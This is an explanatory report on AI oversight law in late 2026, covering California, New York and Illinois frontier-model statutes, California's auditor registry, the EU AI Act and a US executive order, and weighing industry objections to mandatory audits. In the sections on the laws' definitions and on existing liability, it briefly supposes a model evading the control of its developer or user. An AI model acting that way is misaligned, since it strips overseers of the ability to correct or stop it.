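# Industry resistance to AI regulation, and the politics of certification and independent oversight

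## What mandatory oversight of AI consists of, and which rules exist

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking AI systems, and the companies that build them, against a safety standard. It is mandatory when a law requires the check and penalises companies that refuse it. Most of the political argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers usually identify these companies by their revenue and by a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. This computation is counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

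Until the end of 2025, American developers managed catastrophic risks almost entirely through self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and enforces on itself. They published their own safety policies, tested their own models, and chose when to let in outside testers. State legislatures have since begun to replace parts of that arrangement with binding law. AI companies, their investors and their trade groups have fought many of the proposals, while some of the largest developers now ask for mandatory rules. People on both sides use "audit" and "certification" to mean quite different things. Much of the dispute is about which kind of check a law would require, and whether anyone could use it to stop a release.

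### From disclosure to licensing

Disclosure is the lightest form of oversight. A law requires the company to publish information such as how it assesses danger, what tests it ran before a release, and what has gone wrong since. The company decides what to write on each topic the legislature lists. No one inspects the company, though regulators, journalists and rivals can examine what it publishes. Writing the documents costs the company little, and no one can block a release. Authorities can penalize a company that publishes a falsehood or breaks a published commitment.

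Compulsory internal checks go one step further, because the company must also do the work it describes, which includes assessing risks, keeping records and putting someone in charge. The standard may come from a statute, a technical standards body or the company's own policy. The company's own staff carry out the inspections at its expense, and its managers decide when to release the system. How well the checks work depends largely on whether staff who find a problem can overrule managers who want to release on schedule.

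In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's safety claims and practices against stated criteria and writes a report. The criteria may come from a statute or from the company's own policy. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. A bad report can embarrass the company or give a prosecutor evidence, but it does not stop a release unless another rule requires that.

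Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or company meets a standard, often one written by a specialised standards organisation. The applicant pays, and the certifier inspects and then grants or refuses the certificate. A refusal keeps a product off the market only if the law forbids selling it without a certificate. When certification is voluntary, the company can still sell the product but loses some reputation and perhaps some customers.

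Under licensing, a company may not sell a product or carry on an activity until a public agency gives permission. New medicines reach the market this way. The agency sets or approves the standard, reviews the evidence (much of which the applicant has paid to produce) and often charges a fee. American drafters also call roughly the same thing "preclearance" or "permitting".

Delegated oversight is inspection by private bodies under the authority and supervision of government. Unlike in an ordinary audit contract, the government decides who may inspect, reviews how well they do it, and can withdraw their approval. Its main tool for this is accreditation, the official approval of auditors or certifiers, as distinct from certification, which applies to a model or a company. Accrediting auditors does not in itself require developers to hire them.

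Auditing a company also differs from testing a model. Evaluators test a model by setting it tasks, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and scoring what it does. A compliance auditor reads the company's records, interviews its staff, and checks that the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. How closely a developer follows its written procedures does not determine whether its model is dangerous.

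Both activities are often called "third-party assessment", as in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The centre, a digital-rights group, thinks outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what they are designed to measure, and that there is little agreement among experts about which risks are most important. Compliance audits have the same weakness, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran a test without knowing whether the test would have caught a problem.

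### The rules in December 2026

By early December 2026, three American states had laws aimed at frontier developers, the European Union had its AI Act, and the US federal government had an executive order, but none of these measures amounted to licensing.

| Instrument | Binding on developers? | Who inspects | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Yes | The developer | None |
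| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | The developer | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Yes | An outside auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | None on safety grounds |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No; they regulate auditors | Auditors whom the state designates or registers | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes | Mostly the provider, sometimes an accredited private body | Yes: no lawful sale without a completed assessment |
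| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Yes | The provider; the European Commission may run its own evaluation | The Commission can require restriction or withdrawal |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | Federal agencies, chiefly the National Security Agency | None |

### California and New York: disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first, followed by New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares the two. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and both put their heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

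A large frontier developer in either state must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

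The two states' laws differ mostly in timing and penalties. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and caps penalties at $1 million. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report, sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and requires developers to renew a registration every two years. Both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent harm.

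Law firms describe New York's thresholds differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, gives New York a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk and an extra test of $100 million in computing costs. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common template across the three states and cites New York's amended act. Skadden's figures seem to come from the version before the amendment.

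Neither state requires an audit. A developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins classifies this as a policy commitment that the company words itself. A developer that makes little use of them can apparently comply by saying so.

### Illinois: the first compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 according to Levi and colleagues, or 7 July according to Latham & Watkins. Most of the law, including its thresholds, copies the California and New York template, but the audit requirement is new. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

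A large frontier developer must retain an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The developer chooses the auditor, and the state keeps no list of approved firms. The firm must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result. These are real safeguards, but they don't address the auditor's interest in being hired again the next year.

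The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have the power to do their jobs. The auditor must disclose its methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

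Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency-management agency and the attorney general. Permitted grounds for redaction include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The two offices may ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact what it shows them on the same grounds, so the Act does not guarantee that anyone in government reads the full report. The Act also sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit.

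The text the Illinois General Assembly passed limits the compulsory compliance audit to Section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general.

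Section 10 mostly requires a developer to write a framework on ten subjects, including risk thresholds and the security of unreleased models, and then to follow it. The Act does not set the thresholds, so a developer that chose lax ones and applied them faithfully would apparently pass. The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This clause may let a determined auditor examine more, because an auditor can hardly check compliance with it without asking whether the company's claims about its models are true.

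Only the attorney general can enforce the main duties, by taking the developer to court. The penalty is capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company commits a violation if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical incident, or breaks its own framework. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, although it may well lead the attorney general to one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 percent of annual sales, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

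Nobody in Illinois can block a model because it is dangerous. The Act's filing requirement looks like a licence but is a form of registration. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the Act gives the agency no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

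Illinois also lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's requirements, if the state agency designates it as substantially equivalent. The federal rule would have to require independent audits at least as strict in substance as the state's own.

### California's approved auditors

California has instead started with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or misrepresentation. A designated organisation may take market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment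 does not depend on the findings.

A companion law requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits after that date. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry.

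The two laws create an accreditation system but do not require developers to use it. SB 813 explicitly does not require companies to hire an auditor in order to develop or deploy AI, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. Companies have one incentive to take part, which is that an audit to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Illinois does require audits, but it has no official list of auditors like the one California will have.

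Virginia may follow California. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a way of licensing AI auditors. This would be accreditation as defined above, because the licence would apply to the auditors rather than the models. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects a bill there in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois wording and testified on the California bills, so it has an interest in how these efforts are portrayed. It reports that state lawmakers are basing their standards on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory.

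### The European Union: conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to compulsory certification, although mostly for a different class of product. The Act classes some systems as "high-risk" because of their use, as in hiring, credit scoring or policing, and others because they are safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

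Most high-risk systems do not need an outside inspection. Under Article 43 of the Act, nearly all the listed uses go through "internal control", in which the provider checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation against the requirements. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles sold in Europe. On the five steps above, this is a compulsory internal check with a formal declaration.

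Biometric systems are the main exception among the listed uses. Their providers need an outside assessment unless they have applied the official European standards in full. Medical devices and similar products go through the existing procedures for their sector, which often involve an outside assessor too. In these cases, which cover a minority of systems, Europe delegates oversight to a "notified body", usually a private company that a member state has vetted and designated. The provider pays the notified body and cannot lawfully sell the product unless that body issues a certificate.

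None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Frontier models themselves fall under a separate chapter of the Act, on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025 and requires no conformity assessment. Providers must keep documentation and cooperate with the authorities. Those with the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in this group. The European Commission may evaluate a model itself, and under Article 93 it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. None of the American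 laws gives any official a comparable power. Providers still need no permission to launch a model, so the Commission's power falls short of licensing.

### The federal order of June 2026

The US federal government has gone no further than voluntary review. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mainly about cybersecurity. It directs federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and it lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

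All of this is model testing, and nobody acting under the order examines whether a company keeps its own safety commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the order's assessments to build on work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national-security risks before release.

A developer may decline to hand over a model early, but as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the "covered" label is therefore not voluntary at all. However, the order attaches no duty to the label.

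Section 3(c) of the executive order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models, so officials cannot use the review framework to require a licence. The clause does not stop Congress from creating a licensing requirement, and it does not mention the states. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress", because existing national-security statutes offer no obvious basis for compelling a company to submit a model. China, by contrast, has required filings for generative AI services since 2023.

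The later White House agreement with leading developers, which includes a promise to hire outside auditors by the end of December, is also nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The binding American rules are therefore state laws, which federal law on the same matter could displace through preemption. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a legislative framework that called for preempting state AI laws, but it had not become law, according to SecureWorld's account of the June order. The Justice Department has a task force to challenge such laws in court. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the task force's existence does not by itself displace any state law, because the Commerce Department must first identify a law and refer it to the Justice Department, which must then take up the matter.

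## The case against mandatory rules and audits

In 2026, opponents of AI regulation focused on outside audits, which Illinois made mandatory and Massachusetts was considering. The opponents include trade associations, investors, some developers and the Trump administration, and their interests and objections differ.

### Who objects, and what they have at stake

NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), sent to an Illinois House committee on 26 May, is the most detailed attack on the bill's audit clause. Five weeks later the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), which has many of the same members, wrote jointly with the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) against a similar clause in Massachusetts bill H 5227. Both bills would require any member that counted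 as a large frontier developer to pay for yearly audits.

The trade groups do not speak for every developer. NetChoice notes that its views are not necessarily those of its members, and Capitol Fax's *It's almost a law* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among SB 315's endorsers.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) claims to speak for "Little Tech", its name for startups. It invests in AI companies through funds that run for 10 to 20 years, so it loses money if rules make startups more expensive to build. Its founders and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group wants a single national framework to displace state AI laws.

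Meta has objected most publicly in Europe. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Yet Meta is also one of the six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Meta seems to object more to legal compulsion than to auditors.

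The administration's position is less settled than its slogans suggest. In July 2026 its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who used to work at a16z, ruled out formal licensing, or an "FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The FDA is the US agency that approves new medicines. By October, however, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing the administration's own unpublished framework for frontier models as a "de facto" licensing system.

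These opponents make eight main arguments. Four are that no auditors exist, that the terms are vague, that state laws conflict, and that audits expose secrets. These are largely complaints about how particular bills are written, and a legislature could address them by redrafting the bills. The other four, about innovation, China, existing law and regulators' ignorance, would count against almost any mandate.

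### Missing standards and auditors

SB 315 requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards". NetChoice replies that no standards body, regulator or industry group has written such standards for frontier-model safety, and that nobody certifies auditors to apply them. It therefore calls the requirement impossible to meet, yet companies can still be fined for not meeting it. NetChoice says it is not just asking for more time, because the statute sets no process or timetable for creating the standards.

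CCIA and SIIA make the same argument about H 5227, which would start audits on 1 January 2027, a year earlier than in Illinois. They add that without a trusted framework auditors would reach inconsistent results, and that audits would become "process for process's sake". Both letters deny, in nearly identical sentences, that any "credible or standardized ecosystem" for such audits exists, so they are better read as a single argument than as independent surveys of the market.

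Some people outside the trade groups agree with part of this. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for presenting its requirements as a list of obligations when they are really a sequence, and the most important ones rely on methods nobody has developed yet. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to carry out audits in Illinois at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

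NetChoice asked Illinois to delete the audit clause or, failing that, to commission a study and delay audits until the "necessary foundational elements" were in place. CCIA and SIIA want Massachusetts to study the matter first, as they say Virginia and Connecticut have chosen to do. The study would examine whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent, and whether it should license them.

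Neither letter proposes a date by which audits should start if the answers are favourable. A date would make this an ordinary request to redraft the bill. As the letters stand, developers would stay unaudited until someone wrote the standards, and the developers employ many of the people best able to write them.

### Vague terms

NetChoice's second argument is that the requirements are too vague to audit, however many good auditors there are. It says SB 315 forbids companies to deploy a model that poses "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but does not say whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe is reasonable, or a 0.01 percent chance. NetChoice also asks whether "meaningful human oversight" means that a person reviews every decision or every tenth one, and objects to a child-safety provision about "severe emotional distress" because children differ in what distresses them. It concludes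 that an audit against such terms would be "theater".

Most of this does not match the version of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly passed, which does not contain the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk", a child-safety provision, or a ban on deploying dangerous models. The Senate had approved that version on 21 May, five days before NetChoice testified, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows no later amendment by the House. All three appear in an earlier House bill, HB 4705, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. NetChoice may have taken them from there or from an earlier draft of SB 315.

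Even so, the argument deserves an answer, because a stronger law would probably need a term like "unreasonable risk". American product law has used the phrase for decades. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must notify the government if it learns that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, and it faces penalties if it doesn't. The statute sets no numerical threshold, so the company has to judge the risk for itself before any court has ruled on the product, which is the position NetChoice calls impossible.

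Courts have also worked out how to reason about the term. In a well-known formula from 1947, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

NetChoice's question has no answer as posed, because whether a risk is reasonable depends on what it would cost to reduce it. The Illinois Act sets its property-damage threshold at $1 billion. A 0.1 percent chance of a loss that size is an expected loss of $1 million, and a 0.01 percent chance is an expected loss of $100,000. At either probability, a developer would be acting unreasonably if it refused a $50,000 safeguard, but not if it refused a $10 million one.

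This only partly answers the objection. Makers of ladders and cars can estimate *P* from years of injury records, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. Vague standards can also make a regulator's rules easier to overturn in court. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of a national ban on asbestos, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with an "unreasonable risk". An auditor asked to certify in advance that a new model posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe would be mostly guessing, and NetChoice's criticism would have been fair if made of HB 4705.

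SB 315 gives auditors the easier task of checking whether the developer has done what the Act and its own published framework require. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The phrase "meaningful human oversight" remains in the Act only in the definition of the catastrophes a framework must address. At a hearing on 20 May, a representative of TechNet, another industry group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", the Daily Herald reported. Auditors will still have to decide whether a company has "substantially complied", which is the kind of judgement auditors make in other fields.

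### Conflicting state laws

A model released online reaches every state at once. If each state writes its own rules, a developer has to follow all of them, and a startup has fewer lawyers for this than Google does. Opponents conclude that Congress alone should regulate how companies build models. McCune and Perault, two a16z policy staff, put the number of state AI bills at roughly 1,500 in the 2026 sessions in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, after more than 1,000 the year before, around 200 of which became law. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* warns that startups would have to take engineers off their products to comply, and that patchworks "have the power to cripple Little Tech".

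The firm also doubts that courts will fix the problem. The dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine, lets judges strike down a state law that burdens out-of-state commerce too heavily for the benefit it brings. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that judges almost never have the data to make that comparison well.

State laws on frontier safety, however, are not yet much of a patchwork. Illinois copied most of its law from California and New York, and Latham & Watkins tells developers that a compliance programme built for those two states should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. Where deadlines differ, a company can meet the shortest. Levi and colleagues still call the result an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the same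 three laws as "essentially a national framework". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in it. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Illinois has also barred its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

Audits could change this, because if Massachusetts and several other states each required a yearly audit of compliance with their own statute, a developer might have to commission several overlapping reports unless the states accepted one another's. State bills already vary widely outside frontier safety. Perault describes a Tennessee bill whose first draft would have made using AI for work that requires a licence, such as law or medicine, a crime on the level of first-degree murder. Perault says legislators have since improved the bill.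 The first draft is a good argument for a federal law on such uses, but it has little bearing on SB 315.

a16z wants a single national rule that is considerably weaker than the state laws it would replace. A federal audit law that displaced state audit laws would fully meet the patchwork objection, but the firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* does not require audits or safety frameworks. It proposes a national standard under which developers would disclose who built a model, when it came out, what it is for, which languages it supports and its terms of use. A federal office would also test models for dangerous capabilities. When McCune mentions that Democrats want something like California's SB 53 in a federal law, Perault answers that the firm would strongly oppose it.

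### Trade secrets

A frontier developer's most valuable property includes its model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves) and its training methods. An audit gives outsiders access to some of a company's secrets, and every additional person with access could leak them or be hacked. Opponents conclude that compulsory audits threaten the developer's investment, and also public safety if someone steals the weights of a dangerous model.

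In the winter of 2024–25, general-purpose model providers objected to a draft of the EU's code of practice that would have given outside evaluators "white-box" access to a model's weights and internal workings, and "grey-box" access to only some of the internals. Their *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which does not name the companies behind it, was marked confidential but later appeared in the German parliament's lobbying register. The providers called such access a "red line". They wanted evaluators to work only through an API, sending the model questions and reading its answers, and did not want them to be able to publish results.

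They also argued that white-box access would conflict with the draft's own security provisions. But elsewhere in the paper they asked to remove two of those provisions, which covered protecting stored weights and controlling who can use them. They said that existing law already covered protecting weights. That may be so, but the request weakens their security argument for keeping evaluators out.

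The objection is strongest against deep technical testing, because an evaluator who copies a model's weights can cause damage that a contract can't undo. But evaluators can work on the developer's own machines without taking anything away. API access alone protects the weights better, but it doesn't let outsiders examine why a model behaved as it did.

The trade-secrets objection has much less force against a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, which relies mostly on documents and interviews. The Act lets the developer restrict what the auditor copies or writes down, and it exempts the unredacted report and the auditor's working papers from public-records requests if they reach the state. According to the Daily Herald, amendments on protecting proprietary information followed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others. Legislators have largely accepted the trade-secrets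 argument. They may have conceded too much, because an auditor who cannot take notes will find it harder to document a problem.

### The cost to innovation

NetChoice argues that spending on auditors, internal assessments and regulatory staff leaves developers less money for improving their models and for safety research. Investors dislike costs they cannot estimate, it says, so they would pay less for companies that face undefined audits. Small companies would suffer most, in its view, because large ones can spread the expense over more revenue. Researchers and capital would then move to places with clearer rules or none. NetChoice concludes that Illinois would lose jobs and investment, and that AI development might slow across the country.

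Providers of general-purpose AI make a narrower version of the argument. They told the drafters of the European code that repeating evaluations every six months, whether or not a model had changed, would take safety staff away from more useful work. They also wanted to remove a requirement to assess whether each company was following its own safety framework, because they said the requirement resembled a compliance audit and diverted resources from reducing risk.

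Perault considers the costs certain but the benefits doubtful. The a16z staff describe audits and impact assessments as "paperwork proposals", and Perault says an impact assessment has only a small chance of preventing fraud, for example.

The firm also opposes voluntary schemes. Under some proposals, a company could choose to seek certification and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. California's SB 813 offers a mild version of this incentive. Perault considers such schemes a form of licensing, because a startup that could not afford certification would compete against certified rivals that had a legal advantage. On this view, no audit rule would be acceptable, however clear its terms or generous its timetable.

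### The race with China

According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026), Krishnan argued that heavy regulation could weaken America's lead over China. Stan reports the same argument from the companies funding the midterm campaigns, who say that fifty state regimes would hand China an edge. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The United States leads China in AI, but narrowly enough to lose the lead.
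2. Compulsory rules would slow American developers significantly.
3. Chinese developers face no comparable burden.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

The third premise is wrong as usually stated. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews such services before they launch. Under technical guidance from 2024, providers should test their models on at least 2,000 questions. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of that year.

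The Chinese system is not a suitable model for American safety law because it is largely concerned with politically sensitive content and exempts research and products that a company does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything. But China's rules for public release are stricter than any of the American state laws, none of which lets an official hold up a launch. Chinese companies have continued to release strong models under this system, though nobody knows how fast they would have moved without its checks.

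Whether the second premise holds depends on the rule. A licence that took six months to obtain could matter greatly in a close race. An annual audit that cannot stop a release would take money and staff time, but it need not delay a model. The administration seems to accept this distinction, since its June order set up a voluntary review rather than a licence.

The fourth premise is the hardest to settle, because it requires comparing the danger of a Chinese lead with the danger of an accident or theft at an American company. People who think frontier models could cause a catastrophe will not put speed above all else. The China argument is a serious objection to slow licensing, but it gives little reason to exempt a company from publishing its safety plan and letting someone check that it followed the plan.

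### Whether existing law is enough

a16z summarises its approach as regulating use, not development. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and so is discrimination in hiring. If courts and agencies punish people who use AI to do harm, and make companies pay for harm they negligently cause, then everyone already has a reason to take care. New duties on developers would add paperwork without making anyone safer. Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Steven Sinofsky: AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, give a similar view from Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who thinks existing laws may already cover many of the risks that people attribute to AI.

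This argument is largely persuasive for everyday harms. A fraud victim needs a prosecutor with enough money and expertise more than a new AI statute, and the *Roadmap* asks Congress to fund enforcement.

The argument is weaker for the catastrophes the state laws address. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability, which makes a company pay after an accident, with regulation, which sets rules beforehand. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than the government does, but badly when victims cannot prove who caused the harm or when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. A company that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to guard against a disaster that would cost several times as much. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen could involve both problems.

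Punishing harmful use also requires a user to punish. The state laws cover three kinds of catastrophe, one of which is a model evading the control of its developer or user. In that case, there may be no wrongdoer to prosecute except the developer. The Illinois Act leaves existing legal duties in place, so it supplements liability. The frameworks and audit reports published under it could help a court decide whether a developer had been careless.

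a16z also wants to limit the liability it relies on. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* warns that if plaintiffs regularly won cases against developers over misuse by other people, liability might "dramatically suppress AI development". An Illinois bill from February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would go further. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under such a law a merely negligent developer would owe nothing. There are reasonable arguments for narrow liability and reasonable arguments for light regulation, but a legislature that accepted both would leave developers with little legal reason to prevent a catastrophe.

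### What regulators cannot know

Critics of early regulation often draw on two older ideas. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and changes constantly, so no central authority can collect it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in which governments can still change a technology's course while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

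Applied to AI, the argument is that regulators know less than developers, the technology changes faster than statutes, and rules written now will therefore target the wrong risks. Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado: Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, welcomed the veto of California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. The *Roadmap* asks lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. The argument is compatible with some legislation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes for a "light-touch" federal law.

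Neither Collingridge nor Hayek gives much support to simply waiting. The second half of Collingridge's dilemma is that governments that wait for proof find it expensive to act. He advised preferring decisions that people can reverse if they turn out badly. Hayek was writing about central planning, and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted that governments can restrict poisonous substances and require sanitary conditions at work in a competitive economy. If developers know the most about the risks, that is also a reason to make them disclose what they know.

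The state laws let each company choose its own thresholds and tests, so they already rely heavily on developers' knowledge. The objection is much stronger against a licensing agency that would have to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. It is also somewhat inconsistent to call for evidence before rules while opposing safety reports, since the reports are one way governments could get that evidence.

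Still, the critics have a point about anything written into a statute. Dangerous capabilities may appear in models below the American laws' computing thresholds or at companies below their revenue thresholds, a possibility acknowledged in HB 4705's findings. That bill would have let the attorney general update its definitions by rule. Under SB 315, the state agency can only recommend changes to the legislature, in annual reports that need not begin until January 2029.

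## The case for oversight designed with the industry

Some AI companies accept mandatory oversight but want to help design it. They also want Congress to replace the state laws with a single national rule. OpenAI has set out this position in the most detail, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body.

The main argument for designing oversight with the industry is that frontier developers employ most of the people who know how to test a frontier model. A regulator that kept the developers at a distance would probably write worse rules and take longer to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology, which criticises OpenAI's plan, agrees that a credible public evaluator would have to hire people from the frontier laboratories, because few others have the skills. The companies would benefit too, because they would get a predictable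 rule, an end to new state requirements, and a say in the standards they have to meet.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week as the executive order on voluntary review. OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states experiment first, Congress adopts the parts they agree on, and federal law then displaces state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep control of other subjects, such as child protection and electricity policy.

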